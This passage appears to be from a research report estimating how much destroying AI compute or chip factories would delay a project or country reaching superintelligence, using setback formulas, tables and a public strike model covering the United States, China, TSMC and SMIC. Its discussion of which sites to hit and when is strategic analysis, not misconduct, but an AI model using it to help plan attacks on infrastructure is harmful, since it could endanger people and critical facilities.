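Better data might explain both. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because Alibaba trained it on data that resembles the tasks used to test models. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to write problems and solutions. Millidge argued from experience in the field, without measurements, but proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and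 new data with the same compute.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports almost exactly that experiment. The team chose a publicly documented model design and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, newer data brought a 12-fold efficiency gain, and newer model designs brought a 3.7-fold gain.

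Improving both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. As in the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues, combining separate gains overstates the total.

Results for other small models are broadly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of training, where OpenAI paid roughly $43,000 in 2019. The essay divides the 600-fold saving as follows:

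- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from software that makes better use of the chips
- 8× from better data

Excluding hardware, these guesses give a 100-fold gain over seven years, or 1.9× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a higher figure for a similar target. It credits algorithms with cutting the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5× a year.

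Runs of this size therefore seem to gain about 1.5× to 2.5× a year, less than most estimates for the field as a whole. These figures leave out most of the gains from distillation and from teaching models to reason, so they are probably too low for a small project that can use both.

Better data may even help small training runs more than large ones. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose carefully what it learns. A large model can absorb plenty of mediocre text, and strict filtering can leave so little text that the model must be trained on it many times, which is less effective. Dwarkesh Podcast gives this as a reason to expect smaller gains from better data in large models. Forethought cites a paper with the stronger finding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

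A collection of text, like an algorithm, survives a strike if there is a copy elsewhere. New data are harder to get, because expert-written problems take money and staff time, and generating text with a model takes inference compute, which the project is short of.

### Distillation

Distillation is one way to get better training data, by generating it with a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many questions or tasks and collects its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. A smaller model, the student, then trains on these examples. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone.

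This saves compute because the student learns from clean, relevant examples, while the teacher's developer had to find the same patterns in a huge quantity of messy text, perhaps also by trial and error. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and took about 3 percent as much compute.

That figure leaves out the compute used to build the teacher, as most measurements of training compute do. This is reasonable for estimating what a follower needs, because somebody else has already built the teacher, but misleading for estimating what the first project to reach a capability needs.

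Through distillation, a student model can learn to match its teacher with little compute, but copying gives it little help in surpassing the teacher. According to Epoch AI, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, but doesn't give them higher capabilities for the same 10^25 FLOP.

As a partial exception, a project can improve somewhat on its starting point by using its own model's answers. A model that thinks for a long time can produce better answers than it gives quickly, and developers can train it, or a successor, on those answers. But long thinking takes a lot of inference compute, so this route is difficult for a project that has just lost most of its chips.

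Distillation therefore helps a rival catch up much more than it helps it be first. After an attack, a project could use a surviving copy of its own best model, or any strong model it can reach over the internet, as the teacher and rebuild something close to it with far less compute. If the goal is ASI, there is no teacher until someone builds it, and whoever does may not let others use it.

Distillation can't fully explain fast catch-up either. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very high rates.

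### Would research turn to smaller runs?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two simple models to show how much depends on scale. In both, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute and *C* is an index of capability. The conventional assumption is

*C* = *A* × *T*

Doubling the quality of the algorithms then always doubles the index, however little compute a project has. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case:

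*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms help here only while *A* is smaller than *T*. Suppose both are 100, so that the index is 10,000. If an attack cuts *T* to 10, the index falls to 10 × 10 = 100, a hundredth of what it was. The project can then raise the index only by getting more chips, because its algorithms are already better than it can use.

The authors use the extreme case, which nobody thinks is literally true, to show why past progress may be a poor guide to what a project can do with a fixed amount of compute. But they also suggest that the past bias toward large runs may have been a choice. Researchers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would benefit from it. They had little reason to look for methods that got the most out of small runs, and they couldn't have tested methods that needed more compute than they had.

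A lasting limit would change those incentives. The paper suggests that researchers might then find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Sanderson and colleagues expect a similar shift if the supply of hardware stops growing.

This is a serious objection to relying on scale dependence, but it applies mainly to long periods of scarcity. A country that expects years of export controls has good reason to redirect its research. A project that expects to replace a destroyed cluster within a year has much less reason to, because methods designed for the smaller cluster might be of little use on the new one.

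There may also be fewer methods left to discover at smaller scales. Forethought describes methods as coming in pools, each of which becomes worth exploring once training runs are large enough. If that is right, a project forced back to a smaller scale can use what others have found there, but has fewer discoveries left to make.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns teaching models to reason. Developers do this mostly by rewarding correct answers, so a model must get some answers right before it can learn. Very small models rarely do, and Forethought cites studies in which they stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones. Forethought thinks the gains from this training probably depend on scale too, but it found no conclusive evidence.

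### A project cut to a tenth of its compute

If a project loses 90 percent of its cluster and researchers elsewhere then publish improvements that would have made the whole cluster ten times as efficient, how much they help the project depends on where the gain comes from.

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain on the remaining tenth | Effective compute compared with before the attack |
|---|---|---|
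| Scale-independent methods | 10× | 100 percent |
| Methods as scale-dependent as the Transformer | about 4× | about 40 percent |
| Methods that need the full cluster to work at all | none | 10 percent |
| Better data | 10×, perhaps more | 100 percent, perhaps more |
| Distillation | 10× up to the teacher's level, little beyond it | 100 percent for catching up, little over 10 percent for going further |

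The 4× is 10 divided by 2.6, the factor by which the Transformer's advantage appears to shrink when compute falls tenfold. To recover fully, the project would need methods worth 26× at full scale.

A project that lost 90% of its compute could still be large by historical standards. If it had been training with 10^26 FLOP, it could now train with 10^25 in the same time, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. It would already have the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, and would be large enough to benefit from both. Scale dependence would take away only part of its gain from methods that nobody has found yet.

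A tiny hidden cluster would lose much more of the gain. By the same arithmetic, a 10× gain would shrink to less than 1× at a thousandth of the original compute, so the new methods would be worse than the old ones.

A project that wants to rebuild a model it had, or match one that a rival has released, can expect most of the measured gains even with a tenth of its chips, because data and distillation both work at that size. A project trying to be first gets little help from distillation and may get less than half the benefit of some new methods. Denial of compute should therefore last considerably longer against a project trying to reach ASI first than against one trying to catch up.

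## How long does destroying compute set a project back?

An attack that destroys 90% of a project's compute would probably delay it by a few months to about three years, depending mainly on whether new chips keep arriving. A project that still receives chips recovers fairly quickly even if its algorithms become only slightly more efficient, while one that is cut off has to rely almost entirely on more efficient algorithms to recover.

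### The setback formula

The setback time is how much later a project reaches a given capability because it lost compute. Suppose a project has just enough compute to train the model it wants, and an attack leaves it with a share *s* of that compute. Better methods then cut the compute it needs by a factor *a* each year. The project may also rebuild, growing its remaining compute by a factor *b* each year.

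After *T* years the project has *s* × *b*^*T* of its original compute, and it needs only 1 / *a*^*T* of it. The project is ready to train again when the two are equal:

*s* × *b*^*T* = 1 / *a*^*T*

Taking logarithms and solving for *T* gives the setback time in years:

*T* = ln(1/*s*) / (ln *a* + ln *b*)

For a 90 percent loss with no rebuilding, *s* is 0.1 and *b* is 1, so ln(1/*s*) is 2.30 and ln *b* is zero. If methods improve 3× a year, ln *a* is 1.10 and the setback is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or 2.1 years. The same calculation for other losses and rates gives these setbacks in years:

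| Compute destroyed | Methods improve 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 90 percent | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 99 percent | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute, so each further tenfold cut adds the same delay. An attacker who destroys 99 percent of the compute gets only twice the delay of one who destroys 90 percent, and has to find many more small sites. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains matters more, since a rate of 60× instead of 3× cuts the delay almost fourfold.

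The right value of *a* depends on the project's goal. If the goal is to match an existing model, *a* is the catch-up rate. At the central value of 10×, a 90 percent loss sets such a project back about a year. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte of storage, and if a copy of the project's old model survives, the project might not need to retrain anything. It would still have the model but would have lost the hardware for running many copies of it.

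A project trying to be first to ASI gains algorithmic efficiency at the frontier rate, which is probably closer to 3× than to 10×, so its setback is closer to two years than to one. If another project reached ASI first, this one could then improve at the catch-up rate, but it would be too late to be first.

### When new chips keep arriving

A project whose suppliers are unharmed doesn't have to wait for better methods to recover, because the chips it had on order will still arrive. Suppose its compute would have grown 2.5× a year without the attack, and every planned delivery is on time.

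Set the project's compute just before the attack to 1. Without the attack it would have had 2.5^*T* after *T* years, so the deliveries over that time add up to 2.5^*T* − 1. Adding the surviving tenth gives 2.5^*T* − 0.9. The project has recovered when

(2.5^*T* − 0.9) × *a*^*T* = 1

With no efficiency gains, *a* is 1 and 2.5^*T* has to reach 1.9. That takes ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.70 years, or about 8 months. With efficiency gains there is no neat solution, but trial and error works:

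- At 3× a year, the setback is 0.45 years, or about 5 months. By then the project has 0.61 of its old compute, each unit of which is worth 1.64 times as much as before.
- At 10× a year, it is 0.34 years, or about 4 months. The project has 0.46 of its old compute, worth 2.17 times as much.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the attack, the growth rate and the perfect deliveries are all assumed. The project has to make up a factor of ten through new chips and better methods. If methods improve 3× a year, new chips supply a factor of 6.1 and better methods 1.64, so methods account for a little over a fifth of the recovery on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve 10× a year, they account for about a third. Better methods shorten the setback from 8 months to 5 at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one.

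Efficiency matters much more when an attacker also blocks deliveries of new compute. The next table shows the setback, in months, for a project that loses 90 percent of its compute and then receives only part of what it planned to buy.

| Planned deliveries that arrive | No efficiency gains | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Half | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| A tenth | 30 | 14 | 9 |
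| None | no recovery | 25 | 12 |

In the bottom row, a project with no efficiency gains never recovers, while one whose methods improve 10× a year recovers in a year. Falling compute requirements therefore weaken the strongest form of denial the most. If a rival can buy replacements, a single strike delays it only briefly, however slowly its methods improve.

(The row for a tenth of deliveries matches the original formula with *b* = 2.5. When the stock and the deliveries shrink by the same proportion, the project keeps growing at its old rate from a smaller base.)

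### Striking the chip factories

To reach the lower rows of that table, an attacker has to cut off the supply of chips, which depends on a handful of firms. Besides the chip factories, Barnett points to the makers of the specialized memory the chips need and of the lithography machines that print their circuits. A project is unlikely to find a quick way around the loss, because new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

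The best time to strike factories is not the best time to strike clusters. Take the same project again, with methods improving 3× a year and compute growing 2.5× a year, and let the attack come either when the project has just enough compute or one or two years earlier. The setbacks, again in months, are:

| The attack removes | Just enough compute | One year earlier | Two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
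| 90 percent of existing compute | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 percent of future deliveries | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Both | 14 | 14 | 14 |

An early strike on a cluster achieves little because the cluster is still small. Two years before it is ready, the project has only 16 percent of its eventual compute, and losing most of that hardly matters if the rest is on its way. Strikes on chip factories, by contrast, work well years ahead but do nothing to a project that has already installed all the chips it needs.

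The AI Futures Model, a more elaborate model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), shows the same dependence on timing. It predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach ASI. With one set of parameters, it puts full automation of coding in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, a delay of about nine years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, a delay of about one year.

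### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A 2026 strike model, whose code is public, puts these pieces together for real countries. Its author wanted to know how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if an enemy destroyed its AI compute. The model compares the date on which a country reaches a target with and without an attack. It has four main inputs:

- The target is an amount of effective compute, set at the level expected to produce either a superhuman AI researcher or ASI.
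- A forecast of global chip production, combined with data on known clusters, gives each country's compute. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total. The author lets this fall to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers.
- Software progress comes from the AI Futures Model, in which methods improve faster when researchers have more compute.
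- The user chooses how much compute the attack destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether it continues afterwards, and whether the government then gives the surviving compute to one company.

The smallest attacks in the model hit either data centers or factories, but not both. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute has very little effect on the overall timeline, because each year brings more new compute than the year before and the loss soon becomes small by comparison. The same growth explains the top row of the last table.

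Striking only the supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The author counts fewer than about a dozen advanced chip factories and packaging plants, where workers join finished chips to their memory. Destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if the attack spared the makers of memory chips and lithography machines. The modeled attack covers only TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI chips, and SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart. The effect fades once most of the necessary chips are in place, at about the time powerful models would start to give governments hard evidence of the danger.

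A medium attack destroys most of the existing compute and cuts off new chips. Combining the two doesn't raise the peak delay by much, but the delay stays high for longer as ASI approaches. The simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern, with a 14-month delay whenever the attack comes. Once most of the existing compute is gone, the defender depends on new chips, so cutting them off still matters late in the race.

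In the largest attack, the enemy destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month. The enemy also destroys the chip factories, so the country can add little. This attack is much more effective, partly because losing the same amount of compute hurts a project more when it has less left. Losing 10 units hardly slows a project that has 100 but cripples one that has 11.

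Destroying both the clusters and their supply chain would mean hitting at least several dozen targets, by one conservative estimate, and a single site may have several data halls or grid connections that an attacker has to hit separately. A Chinese attack on the United States would be harder than an American attack on China, because it would involve more targets and China's military is less able to reach them. Attacking TSMC would also hurt China's own AI companies, which rely heavily on the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes.

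### One to five years, or at most three?

In the strike model, attacks of different sizes and at different dates delay a project by roughly one to five years. No attack in the last year before ASI, when strikes on factories have much less effect, causes a delay of more than three years.

The range of one to five years is only a rule of thumb. In a comment beneath *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, someone who appears to be the same author describes a run in which the leading company loses 90 percent of its present and future compute and the enemy also attacks the supply chain. The earliest attacks delay ASI by about 7.5 years for both countries, but the delay falls to six months as the attack approaches the date when the company would have finished training ASI. Strikes on data centers alone barely change the timeline, so the delay they cause is probably below the range too.

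The figures for later strikes are more relevant to a government deciding whether to attack. Few leaders would bomb another country's data centers years in advance based on a forecast. By the time they had good evidence that ASI was close, a strike could no longer cause the longest delays.

In the model, heavy attacks near the end of a project delay it by six months to at most three years, compared with 14 months for a combined attack in the simple tables at 3× a year. Where the model gives a longer delay, this is probably partly because losing compute also slows its search for better software methods, whereas the tables hold that search constant.

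### Pooling the compute that survives

The attacked country can also take compute from other users and give it to its leading project. In the strike model, the government gives one company nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and nine-tenths of all later additions. The company stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research and training.

Giving the leading company most of the surviving compute for research and training undoes most of the delay from the medium attack. As a rough, hypothetical example, suppose the company owns a fifth of the country's AI compute and, as the model assumes, uses 37 percent of its share to serve customers. That leaves it 12.6 percent of the country's compute for research and training. An attack then destroys 90 percent of all AI compute in the country, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest. The company now has 9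 percent of the country's original compute and uses all of it for research and training, so its compute for that work has fallen by less than a third. If it gets no new chips and its methods improve 3× a year, the setback is about 4 months instead of 25.

An attack on factories alone can backfire. In the same example, such an attack destroys no existing compute, so pooling gives the company seven times as much compute for research and training as it had. At a growth rate of 2.5× a year, it would have needed a little over two years to buy that much. One example given with the strike model is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms the American government into nationalizing compute, leaving the leading American company with more than it would otherwise have had.

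Pooling helps less if a country's compute was already concentrated before the attack. If the company in the example had owned half of the country's compute instead of a fifth, pooling would have restored less than a third of its research and training capacity, and the setback would be about 14 months. China may already be moving toward this kind of concentration. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match the American ones. A country that has pooled its compute before an attack has little left to pool afterwards, and its largest clusters are obvious targets.

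The model probably also overstates the benefit of pooling compute, because it counts a surviving chip as equally useful wherever it is. An attacker would hit the largest sites first, so the surviving chips would be in many smaller data centers with different owners and equipment. They would be good enough for experiments and for running copies of an existing AI model, but a single enormous training run is much harder to spread across such sites.

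### Would the country keep building?

The strike model assumes that the defender sticks to its original construction schedule, whatever the cost. Its author admits that private investors and their insurers may not want to pay for billion-dollar buildings that an enemy has shown it will bomb. A government might pay instead if it thought AI important enough. In the simple arithmetic, at 3× a year, halving deliveries after the attack raises the setback from 5 months to 8, and cutting them to a tenth raises it to 14.

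Chips that arrive on time may still sit in crates for months if an attack has destroyed the buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections meant for them. The tables ignore this delay, so the shortest setbacks they give are probably underestimates.

Compute growth may slow even without attacks. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to get from plan to finished model, and that investors will prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each next step. Slower growth makes lost chips harder to replace. If the project's compute would have grown 1.5× a year instead of 2.5×, the setback after a 90 percent loss rises from 8 months to 19 with no efficiency gains. It rises from 5 months to 9 with efficiency gains of 3× a year, and from 4 months to 6 with gains of 10× a year.

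A lasting fall in the growth rate of a project's compute could set it back further than the destruction that caused the fall. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown without an attack. They compared OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the earlier trend. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete half of software tasks that take a person a month by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

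Those delays are longer than most of those in the strike model, even though they don't involve destroying any chips. They depend on the strong assumption that methods improve only as fast as growing compute allows. But they suggest that an attack's effect on later investment may matter more than the immediate damage.

### What the project has already trained

The setback formula treats a project as if it had to start its training run again with whatever compute it has left. In practice, a project that loses its chips can keep its best model and go on improving it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* builds this into a different kind of model, in which capability accumulates:

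d*E*/d*t* = *P* × *S*

Here *E* is the effective compute used to train the project's best model, *P* is the training compute the project uses per year, and *S* is how much effective compute each FLOP yields with current methods. An attack that destroys nine-tenths of the project's chips cuts *P* tenfold but leaves *E* unchanged.

Many earlier models, including the AI Futures Model in its original form, instead multiply all the training compute a project has ever used by the efficiency of its current methods. This works tolerably well while everything grows smoothly, but it misestimates the setback from a sudden loss of compute. If past training compute is cut tenfold to represent the loss, the estimated setback is too long, because the calculation erases most of what the project's model had already learned. Leaving past compute unchanged makes the estimate too short, because each new method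 is then counted as improving training runs that ended years ago.

The accumulating model also shows that the simple formula works for distant goals but overstates the delay for near ones. Suppose the project's hardware had been constant, methods improve 3× a year regardless of the attack, and no new chips arrive. Losing 90 percent of the chips then delays a distant goal by 2.1 years, which matches the formula. A goal that was one year away is delayed by 1.8 years, and one that was three months away by about one year. The delay is shorter for nearer goals because the project's existing model already contains more of the work needed to reach them.

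The main result of *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* is a much larger setback for the project. Takeoff, the stretch of rapid progress that ends in ASI, goes about 6 times slower with a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training (80 percent interval: 3.5 to 8). A takeoff that would have taken one year takes about six.

This calculation allows for slower research after the cut and for improvements that get harder to find as methods advance. It compares a full cluster with a tenth of one and assumes that neither grows, so the result is closest to the strike model's largest attack, where the enemy keeps destroying replacements. A project that can buy new chips would run at a sixth of its normal speed only at first. However, the calculation leaves out that some capabilities may require training a new model from scratch, which would set the project back further.

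### Does software progress run away?

The strike model's author concludes that attacks on compute can delay ASI but not prevent it, and ties this to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods that produce their successors. If that happens, efficiency improves so fast that a small surviving cluster soon becomes sufficient to build ASI. In the setback formula, *a* would rise during the recovery.

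It is uncertain whether software progress would accelerate once AI systems do the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reduces much of the question to one number, *r*, which measures the returns to that research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. The value of *r* depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Even if progress accelerates, it must eventually slow as methods approach the limits of what software can get out of a chip.

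If *r* is below 1, the initial burst of progress fades, and a project short of chips has to wait longer. Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that a software-only explosion is impossible. In their model, if a project's compute permanently stopped growing, its progress would slow toward zero, so cutting off its chips might come close to true denial. *a* would drift down toward 1, and the two-year estimate of the setback from losing 90 percent of compute and getting no new chips would be far too short.

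The two views therefore differ most about an attack that permanently stops the supply of chips. They differ much less about a single strike on a project that can replace its losses within a year, because that project would recover mainly by getting new chips.

### If a smaller cluster gains less

The strike model also treats an efficiency gain as equally large at every scale. If every future method depended on scale as much as the Transformer does, a project with a tenth of its chips and no new ones would have to wait for methods that raise efficiency 26× on a full cluster, not 10×. The setback would be ln 26 ÷ ln *a*, where *a* is the yearly efficiency gain. That is 3.0 years instead of 2.1 if efficiency grows 3× a year, and 1.4 years instead of 1.0 if it grows 10× a year.

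The 40 percent figure is probably too high for most projects. The penalty doesn't seem to apply to gains from better data, and for other methods it shrinks as replacement chips bring the cluster back to its old size. The figure would be too low if the most important future methods worked only on the largest clusters, because a project that had lost its cluster would then have to wait for hardware, however much other projects' methods improved.

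## Does losing compute also slow the search for better methods?

Losing compute almost certainly slows the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. This is the best reply to the erosion argument, which assumes that better methods arrive at the old rate after an attack. Suppose an attack destroys 90 percent of a project's compute and also halves the speed of its research. If the project gets no new chips, it will need twice as long to make up the loss through better methods as it would at the old research speed. How much research slows is uncertain, because many past methods took little compute to develop and a project can use methods that others find.

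### Why research needs chips

Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first and, if it helps, test it on larger ones. The larger tests are expensive but hard to skip, because an idea that looks good in a small model may not in a large one. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and has described many such ideas.

Small tests can also fail to show that an idea is good. Researchers tried multi-query attention, a way to save memory, mainly on small models when it appeared in 2019, and memory was not a problem for those models. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its value became clear only as models grew. A project left with a small cluster may therefore pursue some bad ideas and drop some good ones.

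*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of its models. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists difficulty running experiments as one of the handicaps of developers with little compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

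### How much longer the setback becomes

If methods improve 3× a year and no new chips arrive, losing 90 percent of compute causes a setback of 2.1 years under the setback formula. If the loss also halves the speed of research, the yearly gain falls to the square root of 3, about 1.7×, and the setback doubles to 4.2 years. The attacker would get the same delay by destroying 99 percent of the compute without slowing research.

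Whether halving is the right assumption depends on how much research relies on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means research work by people or AI, and compute means the chips available for research and development. If a project keeps its staff but has a tenth of its chips, its speed falls to 0.1^0.45, or 35 percent of what it was. More generally, if the exponent on compute is *β* and the project keeps a share *s* of its chips, the setback is

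*T* = ln(1/*s*) / (*s*^*β* × ln *a*)

where *a* is the yearly gain before the attack. For a 90 percent loss and a gain of 3× a year, this gives:

| Exponent on compute | Research speed after the loss | Yearly gain after the loss | Setback with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (research needs no chips) | 100 percent | 3× | 2.1 years |
| 0.3 | 50 percent | 1.7× | 4.2 years |
| 0.45 | 35 percent | 1.5× | 5.9 years |
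| 0.5 | 32 percent | 1.4× | 6.6 years |
| 1 (research needs only chips) | 10 percent | 1.1× | 21 years |

Nobody has measured the exponent well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests estimating it from research budgets, because a company that divides its budget as efficiently as it can should spend a share on each input equal to that input's exponent. But companies don't publish those shares. An attempt to use prices to estimate how easily labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

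The longer setbacks in the table are probably overestimates. They are based on the assumption that the project finds all its own methods and that research stays at the lower speed for years. They also don't account for easy discoveries running out more slowly when the search is slower.

The effect is much smaller for a project that can still buy chips. In the earlier example where every planned delivery arrives, halving the speed of research lengthens the setback only from about 5 months to 6.5. Slower research therefore strengthens denial mainly when the attacker has also cut off new chips, which is when efficiency gains weaken denial most.

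### What past methods cost to develop

The only systematic evidence on how much compute research needs comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett wanted to know how far a legal limit on compute would slow the discovery of new methods. The study began with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of their time, whose developers had described their training in unusual detail. Barnett listed 36 pretraining methods used in these models or their direct predecessors and went back to the paper that introduced each one.

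For each method, Barnett estimated two quantities where the paper gave enough detail. The first was the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper, including those built only for comparison. The second was the speed of the hardware, which matters because some methods need many chips for a short time. The table gives this speed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip from 2022.

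| Method | Year | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's data over many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several words ahead | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | unknown |

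Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP to develop. Most of these nine do the same mathematics as before but more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Several of the 36 needed a lot of hardware, and the most demanding used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. Capping the development of each method at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and that American export controls probably haven't slowed it much in rival states.

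A project that lost 90 percent of a very large cluster would still be far above these caps. Barnett's estimates for all 36 methods add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the loss reduced the compute a project could train with from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, the project could still repeat all of those experiments with less than a sixth of what remained.

### What a count of past methods cannot show

This is weaker evidence against the reply than it looks, partly because published papers mostly leave out failures. If researchers try twenty ideas for each one that works, the successful experiment uses only a small part of the total compute. Papers also tend to leave out later work to confirm that a method still helps in much larger models. OpenAI probably wouldn't have used nine-tenths of its research compute for experiments if discovery took as little compute as the catalog suggests. Barnett acknowledges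 both gaps, but points out that researchers may have used more compute than they needed.

The compute used to develop a new method also grew about 2.5× a year, excluding methods that took negligible FLOP. A cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have allowed 17 of the 22 methods from before 2023 but only 4 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024.

If the trend continues to 2028, the typical method will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The project left with 10^25 FLOP could then run only ten such experiments in the time it would once have run a hundred, and would have no compute left to train its main model. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels could slow progress.

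The catalog also counts each method once, regardless of how much it improved efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains since 2017 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. The Transformer's inventors needed only one machine with eight chips, so even a very tight cap would have allowed their work. But the Transformer's benefit depends on scale, and its full value became clear only when others trained much larger models. The Chinchilla research needed about 50 times the compute allowed under the GPT-2 cap.

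Barnett left out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The study also covers a period when leading developers had plenty of chips. Under a lasting shortage, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

### When AI does the research

All the methods in Barnett's catalog date from before AI systems did much research. Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips depends partly on *r*, the returns to research. Epoch AI defines *r* so that doubling a project's cumulative research effort multiplies its algorithmic efficiency by 2^*r*. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency roughly doubles the amount of research the project does per year.

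- If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total effort makes research 2.3 times as fast. The next doubling takes 2 ÷ 2.3, or 87 percent as long, and progress speeds up.
- If *r* is 0.8, research becomes only 1.7 times as fast. The next doubling takes 15 percent longer, and progress slows down.

Under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. If efficiency had grown 10× a year instead, *r* would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1.

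The same paper adds that AI systems have to become better researchers as their general capabilities grow. With an *r* of 1, it calculates that progress would feed on itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which the company's best models rose 16 points, or about 9 percent a point. The paper treats the fourfold figure as too high, but also suggests that the gain per point is rising. The threshold depends on *r*, however. With an *r* of 2.1, it would be only 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent gain.

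### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a sharp disagreement among experts about whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement is about whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a million AI researchers with few chips could choose their experiments so well that they needed hardly any; otherwise, they would have more ideas than they had the compute to test. The model with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 takes a middle position, in which more labor always helps but never fully makes up for missing compute.

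Scale-dependent improvements could cause a second bottleneck. If efficiency rose in the past largely because developers trained bigger models, the usual calculation attributes too much of the gain to research effort and overestimates *r*. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds this argument suggestive, though the evidence for it is shaky. Ho leans toward thinking that compute will prevent an explosion, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 percent. Gains from better data may avoid this bottleneck.

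AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminated that process's compute use, the run would become only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts spurts of progress like this where AI can check results quickly, as when it rewrites code to run faster on a chip, and less progress where checking an idea means training a new kind of model.

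### Faster progress at Anthropic

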